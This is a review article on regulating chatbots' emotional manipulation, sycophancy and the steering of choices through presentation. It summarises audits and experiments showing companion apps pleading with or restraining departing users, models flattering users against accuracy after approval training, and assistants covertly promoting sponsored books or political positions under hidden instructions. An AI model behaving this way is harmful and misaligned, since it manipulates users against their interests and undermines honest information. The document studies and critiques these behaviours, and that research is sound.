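# Regulating emotional manipulation, user autonomy and the presentation of information in chatbots

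## What do manipulation, autonomy and information presentation mean in a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots to look things up, to write, to get advice about money or health, and for company. Each of these uses gives the chatbot some influence over what users believe, feel, buy and do with their time. Anyone who wants to regulate that influence has to say which kinds are objectionable. The terms for doing so come from philosophy, interface design and consumer law, which use the same words in different ways.

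Products fall roughly into two kinds. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, sustains a relationship with its user across conversations, usually under a name and a persona. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an assistant that its maker does not sell mainly for companionship. The distinction is useful, but a general-purpose chatbot can also become a companion. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with people who say they are in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman had used Claude for routine tasks until it added an unrequested acknowledgement to an essay, thanking "my human romantic partner". She read this as a confession and raised the question of their relationship, and a romance followed. Statutes define companion chatbots differently, and a definition based on how a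 company markets its product would not have covered her case.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

A chatbot's output has several sources, which different companies may control, whereas an ordinary website shows the user what a designer put on the page. The model's developer chooses its training text, and a model trained on manipulative writing can learn to reproduce it. The developer then adjusts the model, commonly by asking people to rate sample answers and training it to produce more answers like those they rated highly. Because people tend to like agreement, this training is one likely cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

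The operator is the company that offers the product to the public, and it may also be the developer. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that sets the persona, tone and aims of the conversation and that users normally never see. A few paragraphs of instructions can make a general model act as a girlfriend or a sales agent. Many products also keep a memory of earlier chats, so a remark about loneliness in March can shape a reply in June.

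A chatbot's interface includes the buttons, notifications and default settings around the conversation. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reproduce a pop-up that suggested a break to ChatGPT users after a long session. The button for continuing was large and black, while the option to stop was small text without a border that read "This was helpful". This design is separate from the language model, so the company could change it without changing the model. Behaviors that a model learned in training are harder to remove, and Joshi and colleagues point out that attempts to correct them sometimes fail.

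### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and deception with the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that long summer evenings bring more customers and so more commission, or offers overtime pay, she persuades them, because they can weigh the argument or the offer. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them, because they have only one acceptable option left, though they understand what is going on. If she makes the same threat without the authority to carry it out, she deceives them, because they now act on a false belief.

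For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it or could not easily become aware of it. On this account, manipulation is wider than deception, because true statements can steer people too. For example, someone losing an argument might wear down their partner's resolve by quietly mentioning something from last week that the partner still feels guilty about. Manipulators typically exploit some weakness in how people decide, and they do it better when they target one person's particular weaknesses, but only the hiddenness is strictly necessary.

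Nobody makes decisions free of outside influence. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Susser and colleagues describe an autonomous person as part author of their own life, someone whose own reasons carry authority in their choices. On their account, manipulation is wrong because its hidden influence takes some of that authorship away. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, treats this as a deeper harm than any loss of money. For a chatbot user, autonomy means being able to form and act on one's own choices, including the choice to stop talking.

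Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, and the tactic may be plain to everyone involved. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They argue that if the daughter cannot resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has acted on a bad reason. Klenk replies that whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would then depend on whether the customer noticed. He also expects the hidden-influence view to produce bad policy, because governments would find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to restrain the people who use them.

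Under Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. This fits chatbots fairly well because it covers influence that isn't hidden, and much of what worries people about chatbots happens openly. But by this definition parents manipulate small children all the time, and Klenk accepts that much of this is permissible. A legislator who adopted the definition would still need another test, of harm or of whose interests the influence serves, to pick out the cases worth prohibiting.

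Researchers who study AI systems also disagree about what counts as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats hiddenness as one of several features, including exploited vulnerability and personal targeting, and does not require a case to have them all. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes manipulation as a kind of persuasion, whereas Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for giving reasons. Comparing experiments on "persuasive" chatbots therefore requires checking which sense each one uses.

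The most workable definition of emotional manipulation for regulation is influence that works by exploiting a user's feelings or attachment rather than by giving reasons the user could weigh. The definition applies whether or not the user notices the influence. In chatbots, the most common means of such manipulation is simulated emotion, meaning output in which the chatbot speaks as if it had feelings, needs or a personal bond. Simulated emotion is not manipulative in itself, since a user may ask for it, for example by requesting a love story.

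### Knowing that it is a machine

Another person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that would interrupt cheerful conversations with lines such as "Don't abandon me". She found the lines random and disliked them. Sometimes she comforted the companion, and at other times she pressed "regenerate", which replaces a reply with a new one, and then felt bad, as if she had erased what somebody had said.

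She must have known she was talking to a machine, because the app had a regenerate button. She still felt guilty, and the guilt sometimes changed what she did. On Klenk's view, this can be manipulation even if she sees it clearly. It may also count as manipulation on the hidden-influence view, because although she knew a machine wrote the line, she did not know why it appeared just then or whether it served to keep her on the app. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" would only have told her what she already knew.

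She is a single interviewee from a group that had already chosen to treat a chatbot as a partner, so her story shows only that this can happen. It is consistent with decades of research on human-computer interaction, cited by Hiniker and colleagues, which found that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers while sincerely insisting that they know the computer is not a person.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

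In ordinary speech, manipulation requires a manipulator. Susser and colleagues likewise count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden. If that condition were applied strictly, a lot of chatbot behaviour would not count as manipulation, because a chatbot can say "Don't abandon me" without any employee having written the line or wanted it to appear.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives a simpler example from web design. Automated A/B testing software shows visitors different versions of a page and keeps the one that sells more. The site's owner wanted sales, and may never find out that the winning version relied on a trick. Training a model can work in the same way. Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that if a system's reward depends on what people do, and the system can easily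 change what they do, training will often favour outputs that change their behaviour. This incentive is weak when outputs have little effect on people.

Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and found reports of manipulative patterns arising without a malicious designer. In one study, Krauß and colleagues gave language models neutrally worded requests to build websites, and the resulting sites consistently contained at least one deceptive element, such as an obscured opt-out. A single reviewer selected and coded all 28 studies, so the review is better evidence that such patterns arise than of how often they do.

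One possible substitute for the ordinary notion of intent is a definition discussed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates systematic patterns from random accidents without assuming that software has a mind, but outsiders will often struggle to show what a model was planning. Susser and colleagues offer a more practical idea, that of manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They devised it to address the difficulty of proving an effect on a particular victim, but it can also be used to ask what a company should have expected its product to do. A company that has received a few hundred complaints about a pleading chatbot should expect the chatbot to manipulate users.

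Joshi and colleagues add that products differ. If one company's chatbot lets people leave quietly and another's does not, the second company evidently had an alternative, even if its engineers were surprised by the particular sentence the chatbot produced. The lack of intent is a reason to reduce blame and punishment, but a much weaker reason to let the behaviour continue.

An inspector may not be able to tell from a chatbot's words alone whether it is manipulating the user. In Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. The inspector also needs the context, and usually some evidence of what the developer trained the system to achieve.

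### How an answer is put together

A chatbot can also steer people without appealing to their emotions. Information presentation covers how a product selects, orders, frames, sources and personalises an answer, and who, if anyone, paid for it. Whereas a search engine typically offers a page of links, a chatbot tends to give one answer in fluent prose, and the user does not see what it left out. Selective framing means stressing some information and omitting or playing down the rest, without saying anything false.

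Every answer omits something, so omission alone cannot make an answer manipulative. Joshi and colleagues concede that no product can set out every perspective on every question. A better test is whether people can see roughly why they are being shown the information. In an example from Susser and colleagues, graphic warnings on cigarette packets do not manipulate smokers, who can see roughly why the warnings are there. But suppose it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking. The pictures would be just as accurate, but the public would rightly feel manipulated, because nobody could have guessed why they were shown.

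Chatbot recommendations raise the same doubt. Joshi and colleagues observe that when ChatGPT suggests a product, the user cannot tell whether the suggestion reflects their own chat history, ordinary search results, an affiliate arrangement or some commercial incentive in the ranking. Users may not think to ask. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people take fluency, confidence and apparent empathy as signs of competence, and propose thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets. They also claim that those goals rarely match users' well-being, but their paper argues from earlier research, contains no new measurements and does not establish this. Whether or not the claim is true, the user does not set the chatbot's goals and usually cannot see them.

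### Dark patterns and the CDT taxonomy

Interface designers call much of this "dark patterns", meaning design choices that deceive or manipulate users against their own interests, whether or not anyone intended them to. The term began with websites, where the standard examples are visible, such as a pre-ticked box or an excessively long cancellation page. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that generative AI moves deception into default settings, automated suggestions and conversation, where people find it harder to spot and easier to tolerate.

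Consumer law uses the term "dark patterns" more narrowly than design research does. Joshi and colleagues contrast their usage with that of a 2022 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. In law, dark patterns are unfair or deceptive trade practices, including those that induce people to part with something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers also count psychological harms and harms that build up slowly. They would clearly count a chatbot that persuades a lonely subscriber not to go to bed, but it is doubtful that the legal definition covers this if the subscriber spends no more money and reveals nothing new.

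The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) report of May 2026 uses the wide meaning and applies it to both companion and general-purpose chatbots. The researchers worked deductively, starting from patterns already named in the literature on websites, games, social media and other technologies. They kept the patterns that seemed relevant to chatbots, worked out how each might appear in a conversation, looked for initial examples in current products, and sorted the results into themes. The starting material was hundreds of earlier taxonomies according to the report, but hundreds of patterns according to CDT's abstract. The final list has 37 patterns in five groups.

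| Group | Patterns | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI answered a user who wanted to share a secret with "your secret's safe with me", although company staff may be able to read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Replika advertised "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | ChatGPT ended answers with teasers for what it could reveal next |
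| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion app pleaded with a departing user not to "leave cruelly" |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open |

Of the 37 patterns, 18 concern data or money, which consumer and privacy law already covers at least in part. The narrower legal meaning fits worst for the 11 patterns about engagement and false connection.

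The taxonomy is most useful as a vocabulary. It does not measure how common any pattern is. The authors tested some chatbots themselves with exploratory prompts, but they describe the results as indications of what can happen, not as reproducible findings. A few entries are hypothetical. For example, the authors had no evidence that any company exploits users' moments of vulnerability to show them advertisements, and they had not seen a chatbot demand payment to prevent the loss of something the user already had.

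Some of the examples are also weak. The report lists ChatGPT under "Safety Blackmail" because, after answering questions about laboratory results, it offered to help interpret the user's own. The same reply advised leaving out names and ID numbers, and many people would call that good service. The list also includes hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce, though an error need not exploit anybody. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that users may want some of these designs and that many become harmful mainly in combination. They consider a smaller set objectionable in any setting, including playing on users' emotions, targeting people when they are vulnerable, and sneaky purchases.

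The report's list of recommendations is addressed to chatbot developers and describes what good design should do. To make one of them enforceable, a regulator would have to turn it into a duty by specifying which company owes it, which products and users it covers, what counts as a breach, and what evidence would prove one.

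## How strongly do chatbots press on users' emotions?

Before turning advice about good design into a legal duty, a regulator needs some idea of how often chatbots put emotional pressure on people and how much it affects them. Many people could be exposed to it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

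### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, although they could just close the app. These goodbyes are useful to researchers because the user has announced a choice to leave, and anything that delays them works against that choice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of leading companion apps and a series of experiments on this moment. An initial check found that nearly a quarter of users on three apps said goodbye before leaving.

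The audit team held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently classified the reply. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Both figures are percentages of replies to farewells, and most users leave without saying goodbye.

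The differences between apps matter more than the average, because they show that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. The audit does not show why the other apps apply this pressure. Their developers may have written instructions to do so, or the models may have learned it in training.

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a scripted farewell and was randomly assigned to receive a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies as if it came from a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to give up the app.

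| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
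| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

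Every tactic in the experiment kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The fear-of-missing-out hook was the strongest, and it is the source of the widely repeated claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by "up to 14x". People who got this hook sent over 14 times more messages than people who got a neutral goodbye, which is nearly 16 times as many. The multiple is so large because the neutral group sent almost no messages. After the hook, the average person sent three or four messages and stayed for about 80 seconds.

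Those extra messages may not mean that users wanted to keep talking. Someone who hears that there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is, so the hook practically guarantees a reply. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were replying politely. One answered a string of pleas with "You have been more than enough".

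Participants then rated how they had felt. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hook's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic, but not for the extra time. Enjoyment accounted for none of these effects. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people tested the hook alone. After a 15-minute chat, people who received the hook expected about as much pleasure from continuing as those who did not (57 versus 58 on a 100-point scale), but they were much more curious (68 versus 52). That curiosity accounted for only about six seconds of extra chatting, compared with the roughly 80 seconds the hook added in the first experiment. The hook worked equally well after a five-minute chat, so it does not depend on attachment.

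Guilt had no measurable effect, but the experiment is poor evidence of how a plea affects someone who has a relationship with a companion chatbot. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and were doing a paid task, whereas the woman interviewed by Hiniker and colleagues who felt bad about pressing "regenerate" had a relationship with her companion.

Coercive restraint and emotional neglect made readers more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. The fear-of-missing-out hook, which kept people chatting longest, did not significantly increase any of these inclinations. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the first two tactics but little reason to drop the hook. The hook closely resembles the teasers that Joshi and colleagues found at the end of ChatGPT's answers, so companies that make general-purpose chatbots may have the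 same incentive.

De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. His data are a little more mixed. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye when his team asked them directly, and he reports that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive manipulative intent.

### Pressure during the relationship

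Companion apps also press on users well before they try to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) is a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion. Their companions escalated the relationship quickly, expressed neediness and claimed to be real. Users also described jealous behaviour and pressure for sexual intimacy that they did not always want. The researchers read chat excerpts as well as users' accounts, but the users picked the excerpts, and a few users were enthusiasts who had already posted publicly about their relationships.

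*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the design of five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher worked through each app from a script, bought a subscription and followed the steps to cancel it. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and then 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Colleagues then annotated recordings of the sessions. Linky has slot-machine games, and HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat. Replika's character keeps a "diary", which adds to the illusion that it is active while the app is closed. The group counted 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of humanlike design in total, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026). Such totals depend on how finely the annotators divide a screen, and they do not measure effects on users.

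These studies concentrate on a few big apps. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 apps advertising AI companionship in Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025. One researcher then tried 30 of them, ranging from the most reviewed to the obscure. Sixteen let users publish characters for others to talk to, which makes them closer to interactive fiction. Thirteen offered one or a few companions, often presented as a girlfriend or boyfriend, and Brigham and colleagues think users may disclose more sensitive information to these.

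Some apps directly rewarded intimacy. Linky, for example, gave users in-app currency for uploading photos and supplying their height and weight. When the researcher typed "im depressed", none of the 30 apps added its own notice or referral to the character's reply. The market is too varied to generalize the 37% figure to all 489 apps.

### Loneliness and dependence

Companion chatbots appear to help some users, which makes their emotional pressure harder to condemn. According to Karpas, De Freitas began studying goodbyes after his team found that chatbots made people feel less lonely. He told her that companies could, in theory, provide those benefits without the manipulation, and the result for Flourish supports this.

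Brigham and colleagues cite other studies that found improved wellbeing, as well as an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which 25.4% of posts reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. Such a forum will tend to miss people who were hurt and left. Brigham and colleagues also cite research on Character.AI users in which consistent use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially among those who used chatbots in place of human support. Neither the forum posts nor the surveys can separate the chatbot's effect from the circumstances that led people to it.

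In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

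Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether chatbot use caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the finding most likely to appear in an argument for regulation, but it does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more.

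The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and in them a more humanlike chatbot did not always do more harm. At equal daily use, people who had the expressive voice finished 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than people who typed, and slightly less lonely. The advantage faded among those who talked longest. People assigned personal conversations finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

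These comparisons control for daily time spent chatting, which may hide part of the expressive voice's effect, because that voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Average use across the experiment was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so it did not cover people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey replies. Most of the users they sampled had neutral or practical conversations. A small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and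 very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence. Averages over all users would hide this group almost entirely, so a regulator would need separate data on the heaviest users.

Together, the MIT and OpenAI studies also show that usage data can easily mislead. On the live service, most of the classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. OpenAI employees co-wrote both studies, and outside researchers cannot normally get this kind of data without the company's help.

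### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy in a few steps. The developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second system, called a reward model, to predict those preferences by giving every answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

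1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 times out of 100. A reward model fitted to those choices will score the flattering answer about 0.2 higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. This adjustment favours the higher-scoring answer each time, rather than in proportion to the raters' near-even split, so a slight preference among raters can become a steady habit in the chatbot unless something else in the training counteracts it. A flattering answer can also outscore a more accurate one if raters don't notice the error, and with personal advice there is often no agreed right answer to check against.

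Releasing a chatbot to the public can strengthen the effect, because developers use users' approval of its answers in further training, and people who enjoy the answers come back. OpenAI saw a strong example of this in 2025. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's admission that an updated GPT-4o had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways it had not intended.

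### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. One test, detailed in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had voted against the writer, and the models still said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so the gap between a chatbot and any one friend is probably smaller. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced many of them.

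The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, described in the preprint, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The researchers set the sycophantic version to endorse users' actions at the same rate as commercial models. Afterwards, people who had talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

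The other experiment gave 804 people a written dilemma and a ready-made reply, and the effects were larger, at about two points and 1.3 points. That may be because most people thought the writers of the dilemmas were wrong, and because participants had nothing of their own at stake.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is direct evidence for the first step in the training mechanism. If these participants had been rating answers for a developer, their ratings would have trained its model to flatter.

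The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to bring up their point of view, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the change in judgement. If so, the harm comes partly from what the chatbot leaves out, which the user would have trouble noticing.

The effects held across personality types, demographic groups and attitudes to AI, which weakens the case for protecting only vulnerable users. They also held whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike or a machine-like style, so a ban on simulated emotion would do little to reduce this kind of influence.

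The experiments recorded participants' intentions shortly after a brief exchange with a chatbot, but did not check whether anyone went on to apologise. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own disputes, and a person who had been blaming themselves unfairly might be right to feel vindicated. The experiments also compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who might well have taken the user's side too.

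### Long-term harm, clinical cases and minors

The longest experiment on emotional pressure, loneliness or flattery described here lasted 28 days, whereas a relationship with a companion chatbot can continue for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research is needed on AI's influence under realistic conditions, but that ethical concerns make it difficult. For example, an ethics board would probably not let researchers assign people to use a chatbot for a year if the researchers expected it to make those people dependent.

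The worst reported outcomes are deaths and delusions. Rauh and colleagues list several cases, including the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user and reports that ChatGPT had reinforced a user's delusions. Some of these cases have led to lawsuits. A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, which may be enough to condemn the reply. But people in crisis also seek chatbots out, so the log can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

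Experiments don't help much with this question because they are too small to detect rare events. If heavy use triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000, an experiment with 981 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such case, but a service with 800 million weekly users, the figure Rauh and colleagues give for ChatGPT, would produce 80,000 of them. An experiment can therefore find reassuring average results even if many users are seriously harmed, though this is no evidence that they are.

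The effects on minors are largely unmeasured. De Freitas and Fang both recruited adults, and the average age in Fang's study was 40. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited by Rauh and colleagues, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Teenagers may well be more susceptible to a needy or flattering chatbot, and De Freitas and his co-authors name this as a question for future work. Trends among adults are not a safe guide to the answer, since older participants in Fang's study were slightly more likely to end up dependent. Lawmakers who want special rules for minors can point to what is known about adolescence in general, but neither study measured effects on minors.

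## Can a chatbot steer choices by the way it presents information?

Any chatbot can leave information out of an answer about hotels, loans or elections, just as a sycophantic one may leave out the other side of a quarrel. At least seven features of an answer can push a user towards one option, even if every sentence is true.

| Feature | How it can steer in a chatbot's answer | On a page of search results |
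|---|---|---|
| Selection | The answer names two or three options out of many | Many more options stay in view or a click away |
| Order | One option comes first, or comes last as the conclusion | The ranking may favour someone too, but users can scroll past it |
| Wording | Warm adjectives for one option, flat ones for another | Each seller or publisher describes itself |
| Omission | A fee or a drawback goes unmentioned | Another page on the list may mention it |
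| Sources | Several sources blend into one voice, or one publisher dominates | Users see each source's name before they choose what to read |
| Tone | A guess sounds as confident as an established fact | Pages that disagree appear side by side |
| Tailoring | The arguments fit what the user said today or last month | Past behaviour may change the ranking, but the page can't argue |

Search pages aren't neutral either. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) points out that online shops may rank products partly by the revenue they expect from them. But when a shopper hesitates, a chatbot can offer another reason to buy, which a ranked list cannot do.

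### A choice between two novels

In January 2024, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the UK chat for up to ten minutes with ReadMentorAI, a shopping assistant the team had built on GPT-4. Participants then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The team randomly chose which book the assistant would favour and gave the assistant hidden instructions to stress that book's strengths and play down its weaknesses, without lying. Participants knew the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but didn't know which ones.

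The assistant named the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. It also adapted its pitch to the user's tastes, describing the suspense in *Kafka on the Shore* to someone who liked thrillers and recommending *Norwegian Wood* to someone who liked character-driven stories.

Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. The study compared two groups steered in opposite directions, with no neutral assistant. If steering worked equally well both ways, it changed the choices of about 18 people in 100.

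About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, even though the team offered a bonus for correctly saying whether the assistant had tried to influence them. Noticing did not protect people much, since the assistant also shifted the choices of those who noticed. The team picked two similar books by one author so that few people would have a strong preference, and nobody spent any money. Steering someone away from a product they already want is probably harder.

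### Sponsored books in a real catalogue

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a Kindle book that they would then receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

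| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

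The accuracy score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who saw no bias scored zero.

When the chatbot only put sponsored books first, people's choices did not differ significantly from those made on a search page. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it was much more likely to attach warnings or caveats to the other books. It rarely fabricated information outright. The caveats and the short, flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than any praise did. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a rule against exaggerated praise would miss much of the steering.

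The labels and warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margins of error allow for a reduction of around 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but even then most of the effect would remain. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors without realising that the chatbot's remarks about all the books were part of the promotion. The persuasive chatbot differs from current ChatGPT advertising. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer.

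It is unclear whether these readers were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it is weak evidence, because most people in every group took the dollar, so few can have cared much about their choice. Once participants learned which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Some people evidently objected to the influence once they knew about it. A real sponsor could also do more harm than this experiment did, because it could pay to promote something overpriced or unsuitable.

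### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

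Information persuaded people more than storytelling or moral appeals did. A prompt telling the model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only told it to be persuasive. But the information prompt also made the model less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the team told it to make things up. An accuracy rule would be worth having for its own sake, but it might not reduce persuasion much, because a model can make a one-sided case out of true facts.

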